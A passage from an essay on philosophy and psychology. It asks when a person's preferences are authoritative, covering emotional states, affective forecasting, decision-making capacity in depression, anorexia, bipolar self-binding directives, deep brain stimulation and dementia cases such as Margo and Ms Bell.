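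The researchers call this choice blindness, and they have since shown it in people's choices of jam and tea, their moral principles and their political opinions. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political survey, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger if the researchers had asked them to argue for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people found the same effect. So giving reasons for an opinion can change it as well as express it, and the person may not notice the difference.

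This counts against treating Mara's explanation of her goal as proof of what produced it, but it doesn't show that her goal is unreliable. Most of the participants had no stake in which stranger was prettier, and people noticed about half of the false political answers attributed to them. Better reflection may also help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe, step by step, what had gone through their minds, asking how they had chosen but not why. For those choices, participants noticed the switch 80% of the time.

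## Errors made in emotional states and errors made in calm ones

Two weeks before Mara has to sign her contract, her father has a coughing fit that leaves him grey and frightened. She sits up with him, and at three in the morning she writes an email turning down the job but doesn't send it. By breakfast he seems himself again, and she deletes the email. Most people would say she was right to delete it, but the reason is harder to explain, because she knew nearly as much about his health at three o'clock as she did at eight.

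### Why emotional states may deserve less weight

One reason is that her fear passed within hours, but turning down the post would have affected the next three years, most of which she would have spent in other emotional states. If she can choose when to decide, it seems sensible to decide in a state like the ones she will be in while living with the result.

Strong emotions also narrow a person's attention. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes how a craving shifts an addict's attention from his other goals to getting the drug. After listening to depressing music, people see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces. Anger makes people more certain of their conclusions. While Mara was writing the email, she didn't think about her brother moving in or about the towns that need wells, though she hadn't decided that these things were unimportant.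 The email left out much of what she cares about, so we can discount it without relying on anyone else's view of what is good for her.

*The Behavioral Factors That Influence Person-Centered Social Care*, a review of research, also reports that decisions made in pain, fear or distress are more likely to lead to intense regret. Bodily urges don't always make decisions worse, though. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* cites evidence that hungry people tend to forget their weight goals, but its own results link hunger with better decisions.

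These reasons apply to passing states. They give Mara no reason to discount her attachment to her father, which she still has at breakfast, and only a weak reason to discount a dread that has lasted for weeks. The point about regret also holds only if a calm person can judge fairly what she did when frightened.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein calls a state "hot" if it involves strong emotion, pain or a bodily need such as thirst, and "cold" if it doesn't. He has argued that people in one kind of state tend to misjudge what they would want or do in the other, which is known as the hot-cold empathy gap. People who have just eaten a large meal overestimate how well they will resist food later. Hungry people make the opposite mistake and expect chocolate cake to tempt them even after a large meal. According to Van Boven and colleagues, people can't observe most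 of the ways an emotion changes their attention and motives, so they can't allow for those changes when they imagine being in another state.

In one experiment, people arriving at a campus gym for at least 20 minutes of hard exercise answered a short survey in return for a bottle of water. Researchers randomly assigned them to answer before or after exercising. Everyone read about three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. Of those who had not yet exercised, 61% thought thirst would bother them more than hunger in the hikers' place, compared with 92% of those who had just exercised and were hot and thirsty. When asked about the hikers themselves, 57% of the first group and 88% of the second thought thirst would bother the hikers more.

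The two groups can't both have been right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong, because it didn't measure how people lost in the woods actually feel. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth published a similar study in 2012, using the cold of a Michigan winter instead of exercise. People who answered outdoors were more likely than people indoors to think that a lost hiker would suffer from the cold. This supports the original finding, although it is not an exact repetition. The weather made no difference, however, when the hiker's politics were opposed to the participant's own.

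A second experiment could show which group was wrong. Some people in a room had to decide whether to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience for five dollars. Others in the same room only imagined having the choice. Both groups then predicted whether a randomly chosen person with the real choice would dance, and the lowest payment that person would accept. Those who only imagined the choice overestimated how willing people would be to dance. Van Boven and colleagues report the same result in several of their other studies of embarrassment, but independent repetitions would make the finding more secure.

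The gap also appears in people with long experience of the hot state. Heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose of a substitute drug valued an extra dose, to be given five days later, less than addicts who were still waiting for their maintenance dose. Their current craving didn't affect how much they would want the drug in five days, so it shouldn't have affected their answers.

If calm people underestimate the force of pain and strong emotion, their regrets about what they chose in those states may be mistaken too. Suppose a woman plans to give birth without pain relief, asks for it during labour, and a month later wishes she had held out. Her preferences before and after the birth agree, but she formed both when she wasn't in pain, so their agreement seems a poor reason to conclude that she was wrong to ask for relief.

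Calm planning has its own typical mistakes. According to the review of social care, people often put off important decisions, such as visiting nearby care homes, because they feel calm and assume they will cope with a crisis when it comes. Mara and her brother could easily make this mistake at breakfast. After deleting the email, Mara might also forget that there will be other bad nights and that she will hear about them by phone.

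### Predicting how one will feel

Mara's plan relies on predictions about her feelings. She expects to enjoy the work and to get used to being away. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts and have spent decades comparing them with what people later report feeling.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reported six studies of how long people expect to feel bad after events such as a romantic break-up, an election defeat or a rejection by an employer. In one, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the years after a university granted or refused them tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these predictions with reports from former assistant professors who already knew the outcome. Those still waiting expected a refusal to make them unhappy for longer than it seemed to have made the people who were refused.

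Gilbert and colleagues argue that people have a "psychological immune system", mental processes that make bad events easier to bear. A rejected professor might decide that the department was unpleasant anyway, or discover that he likes his new job. People don't notice these processes, so they don't account for them when they predict how they will feel. People also make errors because they think about one event and forget how much else will be going on. In a study led by Timothy Wilson, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, but the error shrank when they first considered what else they would be doing that week.

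In the tenure study, different people made the predictions and the reports, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the dispute that followed was mostly about the questions researchers ask. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, pointed out that a typical study asks people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Afterwards it asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. The researchers argued that the first question sounds like a question about the event. People who answer it that way will seem to have made an error even when they know themselves perfectly well.

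Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, 394 American students who preferred one of the candidates predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Some predicted how happy they would be in general, and others predicted how happy they would be about his victory. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. John McCain's supporters, for example, predicted about three on a nine-point scale either way. In the days after the election, McCain's supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, but about as unhappy about Obama's victory as they had predicted. Among all the students, predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with later feelings about the result and only 0.30 with later happiness in general.

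A follow-up with 200 students supported the explanation. At least three quarters of those who answered the general question said they took it to mean how they would feel when the election result came to mind.

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies, measuring overestimation in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Overestimation averaged 0.80 when researchers asked people about their general feelings some time after the event, 0.37 when they asked about feelings towards the event after a delay, and about zero when they asked about those feelings right away. The 0.37 figure is closest to Mara's situation, because she would still be thinking about her father months after leaving, but it comes from only a handful of studies and is too uncertain to rule out either no error or a large one.

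In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that the analysis had left out many studies with contrary results, used a faulty classification, miscoded some studies and averaged together experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. These are serious criticisms of the averages, but they don't explain away the election study, in which the same predictions were accurate or inaccurate depending on the question asked later. Both sides accept that people somewhat overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, but they disagree about how much of the apparent error comes from how researchers ask their questions.

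Later research is mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find that people overestimate their future feelings, some that they underestimate them, and some that they predict them accurately. *Using emotion to guide decisions* looked at real choices, including medical students ranking the hospitals where they might train. People predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than the frequency or duration, and said they relied most on intensity when deciding. The medical students who predicted intensity well were more satisfied with their training programmes several months later, although this doesn't prove that their predictions were the reason.

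If this is right, Mara can probably trust her sense of how sad she will be whenever she thinks of her father. She should be more doubtful that she will be miserable for three years, because she will also spend a lot of time thinking about pumps and lunch. The same doubt applies to her hope that the work will make her happy. If she made her plan because she expects to be happier abroad, it is only as reliable as that expectation, however calmly and carefully she considered it. The plan is less vulnerable to this kind of error if she is going because the towns need wells.

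Knowing that people recover from losses can also mislead. Mara would probably get over missing her father's last years, just as most professors get over a refusal. A hedonist would count her recovery as a reason to go. But if she wants to be with him, eventually no longer feeling bad about his absence doesn't give her what she wants.

### Depression

A night of fear is over by morning, but a depressive illness can last for months and change what seems worth doing. If a depressed patient refuses treatment, doctors have to decide whether the patient has decision-making capacity, meaning the abilities a patient needs for their treatment decision to be binding. In the United States, doctors usually look for four abilities: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that these facts apply to oneself, reasoning about the options, and communicating a choice.

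Most patients with depression do well on tests of understanding, reasoning and appreciation. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen's (2013) review, *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, describes a study of 92 patients in hospital with depression. About 5% had impaired understanding, 8% impaired reasoning and 12% impaired appreciation. Clinicians can find higher rates of incapacity. In another study, clinicians using a structured interview judged that 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide about their treatment.

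Some patients lose capacity only temporarily. In one study of patients who lacked capacity, the odds of regaining it over a month of hospital treatment were about five times as high for those with depression as for those with schizophrenia or related disorders. Only 16 of the patients had depression, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

A patient who regains capacity, however, might still refuse the same treatment. The studies that Hindmarch and colleagues collected measured patients' abilities, not whether they later chose differently, so they don't show how often patients who refuse treatment while depressed would still refuse it after recovering. The review describes a severely depressed man, John Smith, who refused treatment for a treatable lung condition. He died before anyone had tried to treat his depression, so nobody knows what he would have chosen without it.

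*Difficult Capacity Cases* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 26 psychiatrists working in general hospitals, reports a better documented change of mind. One of the psychiatrists had treated a man on hunger strike who said that his home country was persecuting him. The psychiatrist diagnosed a delusional disorder, and with medication the delusions faded and the man began to eat. But he was starving himself because of a false belief, and it is harder to say what recovery would correct in a depressed patient who has none.

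The philosopher Carl Elliott argues that some depressed patients fully appreciate a risk but don't care about it. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017) describe an extreme example in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*. A doctor told a 49-year-old woman that electroconvulsive therapy carried a one in 3,000 risk of death, and she agreed to it, saying she hoped to be the one. She understood the number, applied it to herself and chose a suitable way to get what she wanted. Beeker and colleagues conclude that she was not competent to consent because she lacked a basic concern for her own well-being. Her doctors might easily have missed this if she hadn't given her reason, because she was agreeing with them.

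Outsiders also find it hard to recognise depression when the patient is very ill. Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth observed that it can look like "just the way I would think if it happened to me". Some of the psychiatrists interviewed by Kane and colleagues asked themselves whether they would think the same way when, for example, an older patient with kidney disease wanted to stop dialysis. The empathy gap makes such judgements unreliable. According to *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness*, people who decide on behalf of patients tend to rate the patients' quality of life lower than the patients do. A healthy doctor might therefore find a refusal of dialysis reasonable because she can't imagine how anyone on it could enjoy life.

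### Anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa can also pass the standard tests while refusing food they need to survive. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues interviewed patients about how they made such decisions. Some said being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. They said that other parts of their lives had lost value and that the illness had become part of who they were. Tan's team called such values "pathological values" because they seemed to come from the illness rather than the person.

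Other patients described inner conflict. One said that part of her knew she needed help while another part was "screaming at you to run 600 miles in the opposite direction". Another remembered her mother bringing her a bowl of melon in hospital. She badly wanted to eat it, but when the moment came her hands shook and she wanted to throw it across the room.

The patient with the melon, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, knew what she wanted to do but couldn't do it. A patient who ranks thinness above her life may have no such conflict. She can reflect calmly on what matters most to her, reach a stable answer and act on it. If her values are pathological, it must be because of their origin or their content.

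Neither explanation is easy to defend. Beeker and colleagues point out that we can ask whether a decision is authentic only after someone has made it, and that doctors will be tempted to call it inauthentic if they disagree with it. Severe illness can also give people good reasons to change their goals. Someone who learns that he has a year to live may stop caring about his career, and nobody would call that change inauthentic. As for the content of the values, ballet dancers and jockeys also risk their health to stay thin, although few of them would put thinness above life.

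### The ability to value

Some writers have concluded that assessors should look at whether a patient is able to value things at all. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, want to add this to the four standard abilities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A patient who can decide autonomously has a right to make her own medical decisions, even ones that go against her interests.
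2. To decide autonomously, she must be able to deliberate about her goals and act on the result.
3. She can't deliberate about what to do unless something matters to her.
4. So a patient with decision-making capacity must have the ability to value.
5. A patient can have the four standard abilities and lack this one.
6. So assessors should consider it as well.

The first premise is that capacity is distinct from well-being. Someone with capacity may refuse a treatment that would be good for her, and her doctors must accept her refusal. Harcarik and colleagues add that someone who lacks capacity might still be better off without forced treatment.

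They illustrate the third premise with a decision about a flu vaccination. A person might know how likely she is to catch flu, what the side effects are and how long the appointment will take, and still have no reason to go or stay at home unless she also cares about her health, her family's health or her free afternoon. Like Watson, they distinguish valuing something from desiring it.

They divide the ability into four parts, each of which can fail separately. First, a patient has to have values, unlike a severely depressed person who doesn't care whether he lives or dies and refuses treatment only because refusing takes no effort. Second, she has to have access to those values, which someone terrified of needles may lose when he sees the syringe. Third, she has to be able to reason with them, unlike a patient with schizophrenia who agreed to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior cardiologist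 spoke to him and refused whenever a younger doctor came to take him to the operating room. Fourth, she has to be able to act on her conclusion, which the patient with the melon could not do.

The fifth premise is convincing in the case of the man who doesn't care about anything. He can repeat the facts, apply them to himself, list the consequences of each option and say no. It is less convincing in the case of a depressed man who says that he is a burden and that the hospital should give his bed to someone who deserves it. He cares about fairness and his family, and he is reasoning from those values, so he might pass the new test as easily as the old ones. If depression has distorted his decision, it did so by making him think he is worth less than other people, and only someone who rejects that judgment would notice the distortion.

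Appelbaum has objected to adding criteria of this kind. He asks whether a new criterion would identify impaired patients without including unimpaired ones, and whether different assessors would reach the same answer. Harcarik and colleagues say they have no data on this. They suggest that assessors consider the ability when patients pass the usual tests but still seem impaired, and that researchers study how well this works. The objection affects the last step of the argument more than the others, because an ability can be necessary for capacity even if nobody can measure it reliably.

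### Unusual values

Critics also worry that the proposal would let doctors overrule patients whose values they dislike. A doctor who can't understand why anyone would refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds could say that the patient is unable to value his own life.

Harcarik and colleagues reply that assessors should judge a person's ability to value and ignore what the person values. They also require that the impairment be substantial, because everyone is sometimes torn or weak-willed, and that there be good reason to think a dysfunction of the brain or mind caused it. The second requirement is meant to keep people from losing the right to decide just for being eccentric. They give the example of a person who feels that a healthy leg is not part of him and wants a surgeon to remove it. He compares living in constant distress with living with one leg, and chooses the second. His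 feeling about the leg is a symptom of a disorder, but he can still weigh what matters to him and act on it, so they find no impairment in his ability to value.

This protects unusual values quite well, but it also protects the anorexic patient who calmly puts thinness above her life. She has values, knows what they are, reasons with them and acts on them. Harcarik and colleagues explain the patients who are torn, or who want to eat and can't, but those were not the patients who led Tan's team to speak of pathological values. If their account implies that the calm patient has capacity, the doctors must let her starve, and if it implies that she lacks capacity, it seems to need a judgement about what she values.

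Jennifer Hawkins accepts that someone has to make such judgements. She proposes that a patient may lack capacity if she has a condition known to make serious mistakes about her own good more likely, and there is good evidence that she is making one. This gives a clear answer about the anorexic patient, but it requires doctors to know what is good for her independently of what she thinks after reflection. Doctors can more easily claim to know this when the alternative is death at 22 than when someone like Mara is choosing between two reasonable lives.

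### Tests for a distorting state

Psychiatrists have to assess patients while philosophers still disagree about this. Those interviewed by Kane and colleagues asked how long the patient had felt this way, whether the feeling was likely to pass, and whether the decision fit the patient's character. When an elderly man refused painkillers on religious grounds, his psychiatrist learned that he had always been devout and asked a priest to visit him. The priest thought the refusal was in keeping with the man's faith, and the psychiatrist accepted the man's decision.

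Duration is the simplest of these tests. It gives the right answer about Mara's email, and delaying a decision by a day does little harm when nobody is in danger. But some distorting states last a long time. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016) discusses chronic depression, which can last so long that the preferences it produces become part of the person's identity. By the test of duration, those preferences would gain authority every year the illness went untreated. Some accurate feelings, meanwhile, are very brief. A man might feel a moment of panic just before he proposes to someone he doesn't love, and never feel it again.

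Another test is whether the state fits the facts and would change if the facts did. The philosopher Jodi Halpern applies it to a patient she calls Ms. G, who refused dialysis after her husband said he was leaving her. Ms. G was so certain about her future that no evidence could change her mind, and Halpern concludes that she couldn't really deliberate. Yet the woman who hoped to die from electroconvulsive therapy had the odds exactly right. Depressed people may even be good at such estimates, since Beeker and colleagues mention a small study in which patients with worse symptoms judged the risks and benefits of an experimental treatment more accurately. A state can also involve a false belief and still be informative. If Mara mistakenly became convinced that her plane would crash, she might still be right to suspect that she didn't want to go.

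The remaining test is whether the person endorses the decision once the emotional state has passed. This respects the person's own judgement, and it counts against Mara's email, which she was relieved not to have sent. But if Gilbert and colleagues are right about the psychological immune system, people come to terms with most of what happens to them. If Mara had sent the email and stayed at home, she might well have said two years later that it was the best thing she ever did, and she might have said the same about going. One of the psychiatrists described a man with an old leg injury who demanded an amputation against his surgeon's advice, largely, the psychiatrist thought, because he needed to win the argument. He did very well afterwards, working hard at his rehabilitation because he was determined to prove that he had been right.

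## When earlier values and present feelings conflict

Mara could delete her email because she was calm again by breakfast and hadn't sent it. Someone who becomes manic may not be calm again for weeks, and in that time she can empty her bank account and refuse all treatment. If this has happened before, she can give her doctors instructions for the next episode while she is well. Instructions she thought through in March may then conflict with her furious refusal of treatment in June.

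### Asking to be overruled

A self-binding directive is a document in which someone with a mental illness consents in advance to treatment that she expects to refuse during a crisis. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast as they passed the Sirens and told them to ignore his pleas for release. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person signs the directive with a member of her treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

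In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to about 20,000 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 77% of them thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 10% thought it wasn't, and 13% had no view.

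The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide. One supporter, who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote that this "gives back the power to me".

About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds and forget to update the document. But 26 of them said what they think when unwell is still valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, and did far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both.

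These figures probably overstate the support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed any version of the questionnaire. The question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it mentioned respecting a care plan but not using force. Most respondents were also probably well at the time, since few people fill in a form about advance planning during a manic episode. So the survey mainly records what people think, while well, about overruling their own wishes when they are ill.

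About a third of the respondents had experienced compulsory detention, though, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents. That makes it less likely that supporters liked the idea only because they couldn't imagine how detention would feel. Supporting the idea is also different from signing a document. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a review of research, describes two surveys in which 11% and 17% of people with bipolar disorder had formally recorded treatments they wanted, and 10% and 6% had formally refused at least one treatment. Those were ordinary advance statements, which are less drastic than self-binding ones.

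A woman who has had four manic episodes has good reasons, besides being calm, to trust what she thinks when she is well. She has been in both states several times, she returns to the same opinion after each episode, and she has to pay off the debts. The respondent who enjoys mania has drawn a different conclusion from similar experience. A directive could accommodate that conclusion too, by specifying treatment during depression and none during mania.

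Most respondents assumed that staff would apply a directive only after the person had lost decision-making capacity. Some writers have proposed applying it even to someone who still has capacity, so that her long-term values prevail over her change of mind. This would give reflective goals much more authority, but the survey offers little support for it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, by contrast, wants to abolish all involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues think their results challenge that position, because the patients themselves are asking for such treatment.

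### A choice made with the stimulator off

A person who signs a self-binding directive expects to recover and approve of what was done. By contrast, a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease had to decide whether to give up his clear state of mind, perhaps permanently.

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain stimulation for three years. The electrodes in his brain allowed him to move but had also made him manic. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania among the more common psychiatric complications of this treatment. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's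 symptoms became so severe that he couldn't get out of bed, and they found no intermediate setting that avoided both problems.

The patient could leave the stimulator off and live in a nursing home, clear-minded but bedridden, or turn it on and live on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulator was off, so they relied on the choice he made then. He chose stimulation and entered a psychiatric hospital under a legal order, as he had wished.

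The doctors let his reflective judgement decide, and he chose a life in which he would no longer be capable of it. He probably cared about his judgement but cared more about being able to get up and wash himself. Anyone who thinks that a clear mind is always better for a person has to say instead that he chose badly.

Meier and DSa (2025), in *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, point out that a treatment can affect both whether a patient has capacity and what a patient with capacity decides. The doctors made sure that this patient had capacity by turning the stimulator off. But he then had to compare the two lives while lying helpless in one of them, and he might have agreed to almost anything that would let him move. The doctors couldn't put him in a state free of both conditions, where he could consider each with detachment.

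Philosophers disagree about what his choice expressed. Felicitas Kraemer used the case to argue that respecting a patient's competence can conflict with respecting his authenticity, while Walter Glannon discussed it in terms of autonomy. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls such readings somewhat speculative and objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony. This seems right, since a man can choose to walk without any view about which state is the real him.

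Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, argue that it isn't necessarily bad for a treatment to change how someone understands himself, because divorce and bereavement do that too. They think we should ask whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. That makes sense for most patients, but this man's answer might have depended on whether the stimulator was on. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, prefer to judge authenticity by a person's values over time. On that approach, his doctors could compare what he said with the stimulator on and off with what he had cared about before the operation.

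### Margo

In 1991 a medical student named Andrew Firlik wrote about his visits to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump around from day to day. She painted much the same picture in every art class, and she loved peanut butter sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. He imagined that years earlier, when she was healthy, she had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

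Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests. Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that critical interests concern things people think make their lives genuinely better, such as achievements, good relationships and living up to ideals. People believe they would be making a mistake if they stopped wanting these things. Someone who greatly enjoys watching television all day might satisfy her experiential interests but neglect her critical ones.

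Dworkin thinks nothing can serve a person's critical interests unless she endorses it, so we normally consult her present convictions. But Margo no longer has a sense of her life as a whole and can't form new convictions about how it should go, so Dworkin concludes that her earlier ones still apply. Because she had thought that spending her last years with dementia would be bad for her, he holds that it would be, even if she enjoyed those years. He also thinks that treating her would violate her autonomy.

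Dworkin seems to assume that critical interests always outweigh experiential ones. That is hard to accept, because avoiding a month of severe pain surely matters more than making someone's life fit her ideals very slightly better. He could give up the assumption and still argue that Margo's critical interest in avoiding years of dementia is very strong. But he would then have to weigh it against all the enjoyment she would have in those years.

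Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in a 1995 article that the healthy Margo may not have known what she was refusing. People often sign directives without understanding much about dementia, and Margo might have been surprised to learn how contented she would be. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed. She thought doctors should pay attention to Margo as she is now, a woman who enjoys her life.

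The first objection depends on what Margo knew. If she had spent ten years nursing a contented mother with Alzheimer's and still signed the document, we could hardly call her uninformed. Dresser had argued more generally in a 1986 article that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities. On this view, dignity and privacy no longer affect a patient's well-being once she can't understand them, however much she used to care about them. Margo's earlier wish would then not count even if she had been perfectly informed.

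### What a patient can still value

Agnieszka Jaworska agreed with Dworkin that values matter more than enjoyment, but argued in 1999 that he had set the requirements for having values too high. To value something, a person needs to think it is good, be able to say something about why, and recognise that she could be wrong, but she doesn't need a view of her whole life. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this. Their values may concern only what seems right here and now, but they can still feel proud of living up to them and ashamed of failing.

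One of Jaworska's examples is Mr O'Connor, who had been deeply religious and had thought it completely unacceptable to take his own life or refuse treatment that would save it. Alzheimer's made it hard for him to follow complex reasoning, and his beliefs gradually faded. His wife then died, and in his grief he said he was ready to die too. Jaworska thinks we should treat such a patient like anyone else whose values have changed, and go by what he values now.

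Many people want to save Margo because she is happy, and conclude that present feelings should prevail. By that rule, Mr O'Connor's grief should prevail over the faith he held for most of his life. Anyone who would follow Margo's present wishes but Mr O'Connor's past ones is probably relying on the belief that staying alive is good for both of them.

Jaworska later argued that caring about something is enough to give a person a standpoint that settles what is good for him, even if he does not judge the thing to be good. By caring she means a strong, lasting pattern of emotional responses to something the person experiences as important, which is close to an attachment. If she is right, a patient who can no longer explain why his daughter matters to him, but who is happy when she arrives and worries when she is late, still has such a standpoint, and its authority does not depend on reflection.

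### Did she change her mind?

Franklin-Hall thinks that Dworkin and Jaworska both make the mistake of going by either the person's present outlook or her past one, but never both. He avoids cases like Margo's, because questions of life and death may distract us from asking whether former values matter at all. He instead describes Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and has been giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, which brings her real joy. But she used to think it very important to keep these things in the family, and when her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

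On Jaworska's later view, Ms Bell's old wish is irrelevant because she still cares about making people happy. Suppose that three years later she no longer cares about anything. Jaworska would then consult Ms Bell's former values, so keeping the heirlooms would become good for her again. It seems strange for her interest in keeping them to disappear at 85 and return at 88, and stranger still for it to depend on whether she cares about something unrelated.

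Franklin-Hall's own view starts with the reason we usually ignore people's former values. If a healthy woman stops caring about heirlooms, we can ask her why. She understands what she used to see in them, so we can treat her present view as a revision of the old one, even if she never consciously reconsidered it. Franklin-Hall calls her "answerable" for the change. A person whose dementia has left her unable to understand or appreciate her old reasons isn't answerable for dropping them. As the philosopher Dennis McKerlie put it, such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Franklin-Hall therefore treats her old value as her most recent judgment on the matter.

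This doesn't cancel the interests she has now. If a retired scholar no longer understands his research but has come to love sitting with his family, his children can get his last book published and visit more often. Some former values don't last. A woman who loved city life for how it made her feel has no interest in living in a city once it frightens her. Franklin-Hall also discounts values that rested on a wrong prediction about dementia, which answers part of Dresser's objection.

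Franklin-Hall thinks that revising a value depends partly on feeling. In his view, a man who still knows what privacy is but can't feel any of his former concern about it may, too, have lost the ability to reconsider what he used to value. So although Franklin-Hall gives the highest authority to what people value when calm and collected, he doesn't think they can do all of this reflecting without emotion.

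Jennifer Hawkins defends a principle that would rule out his view. She holds that something can directly benefit people at a given time only if they respond positively to it then, or would if they knew about it. Franklin-Hall answers with a story about Jay, who abandoned his family and wants above all for his daughter to forgive him. She leaves a message forgiving him, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. It is hard to believe that her forgiveness did him no good.

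The story shows that we shouldn't judge Jay's good by how he feels on his worst day. But Jay still had the underlying value, so he would have been delighted if his illness had lifted for an hour. Ms Bell may have no such value. Franklin-Hall says it is "but a short step" from Jay's case to hers, but someone who agrees with Hawkins can accept what Franklin-Hall says about Jay without taking that step.

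Franklin-Hall also has to explain what to do when past and present values conflict. He suggests imagining the person as she was just before the illness, watching her present self and sympathising with what that self cares about. We then ask what the earlier person would want, knowing that she is about to take her present self's place. This is a version of Railton's informed adviser, and it has a similar weakness. If the earlier Ms Bell sympathises completely, she will enjoy giving away the silver, but if she sympathises only a little, she will be appalled. The method doesn't specify how much sympathy she should have, so her daughter could easily reach the answer that she herself was hoping for.

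### Bykvist's marriage case

Ms Bell can no longer assess what she used to value. People with sound judgement also change their preferences, and sometimes they can see the change coming. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a woman wondering whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt such high standards for marriage that she will wish she were single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she were married.

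The table shows how she would feel about each life, using numbers from one of Bykvist's examples. A positive number means she likes the idea of that life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| | How she would feel about being married | How she would feel about being single |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

If we tell her to satisfy her preferences, we are telling her to do the opposite of whatever she is going to do. If she is going to marry, she will prefer being single, since 0 is higher than −2, so she should stay single. If she is going to stay single, she will prefer being married, since 8 is higher than 6, so she should marry.

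More information won't necessarily resolve the conflict. If a woman wants to be married only on condition that she will still want it then, she might lose interest once she learned that she would dislike it. But some desires express ideals and don't have this condition. A person who wants to be honest usually wants to be honest even in a future where she has stopped caring about honesty. Similarly, if the woman thinks that marriage is sacred, knowing that she will be unhappy in it may not change her mind.

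Bykvist also shows that two natural principles about preferences can contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for someone if, and only if, she would like it while living it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she was living. Suppose the numbers in the top row of the table were 0 and −2 instead. She would prefer marriage in either case, so by the second principle marriage is better for her. But she would be indifferent to her life if married and would like it if single, so by the first principle only single life is good for her. These results conflict because a life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is.

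He gives up the second principle. He thinks we should compare two lives by how much she would like each one while living it, and ignore what she would think of it from the other life. In the original table, this means comparing −2 for marriage with 6 for single life. Single life is therefore better for her, although she will spend it thinking that marriage would have been better. This sounds odd, but she will like being single and would not like being married.

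This method requires us to compare how strongly two possible versions of a person would feel. Bykvist replies that such comparisons are common, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. A more serious problem is that the method seems to rate too highly lives that change people for the worse. If someone would become a liar and be very pleased with himself, the method gives no weight to his present wish to be honest when assessing that life. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he counts are rational and autonomous, and he allows that we may also need to ask whether the lives are equally worthwhile. Those conditions may exclude the contented liar, but then much of the judgment depends on them rather than on the comparison of feelings.

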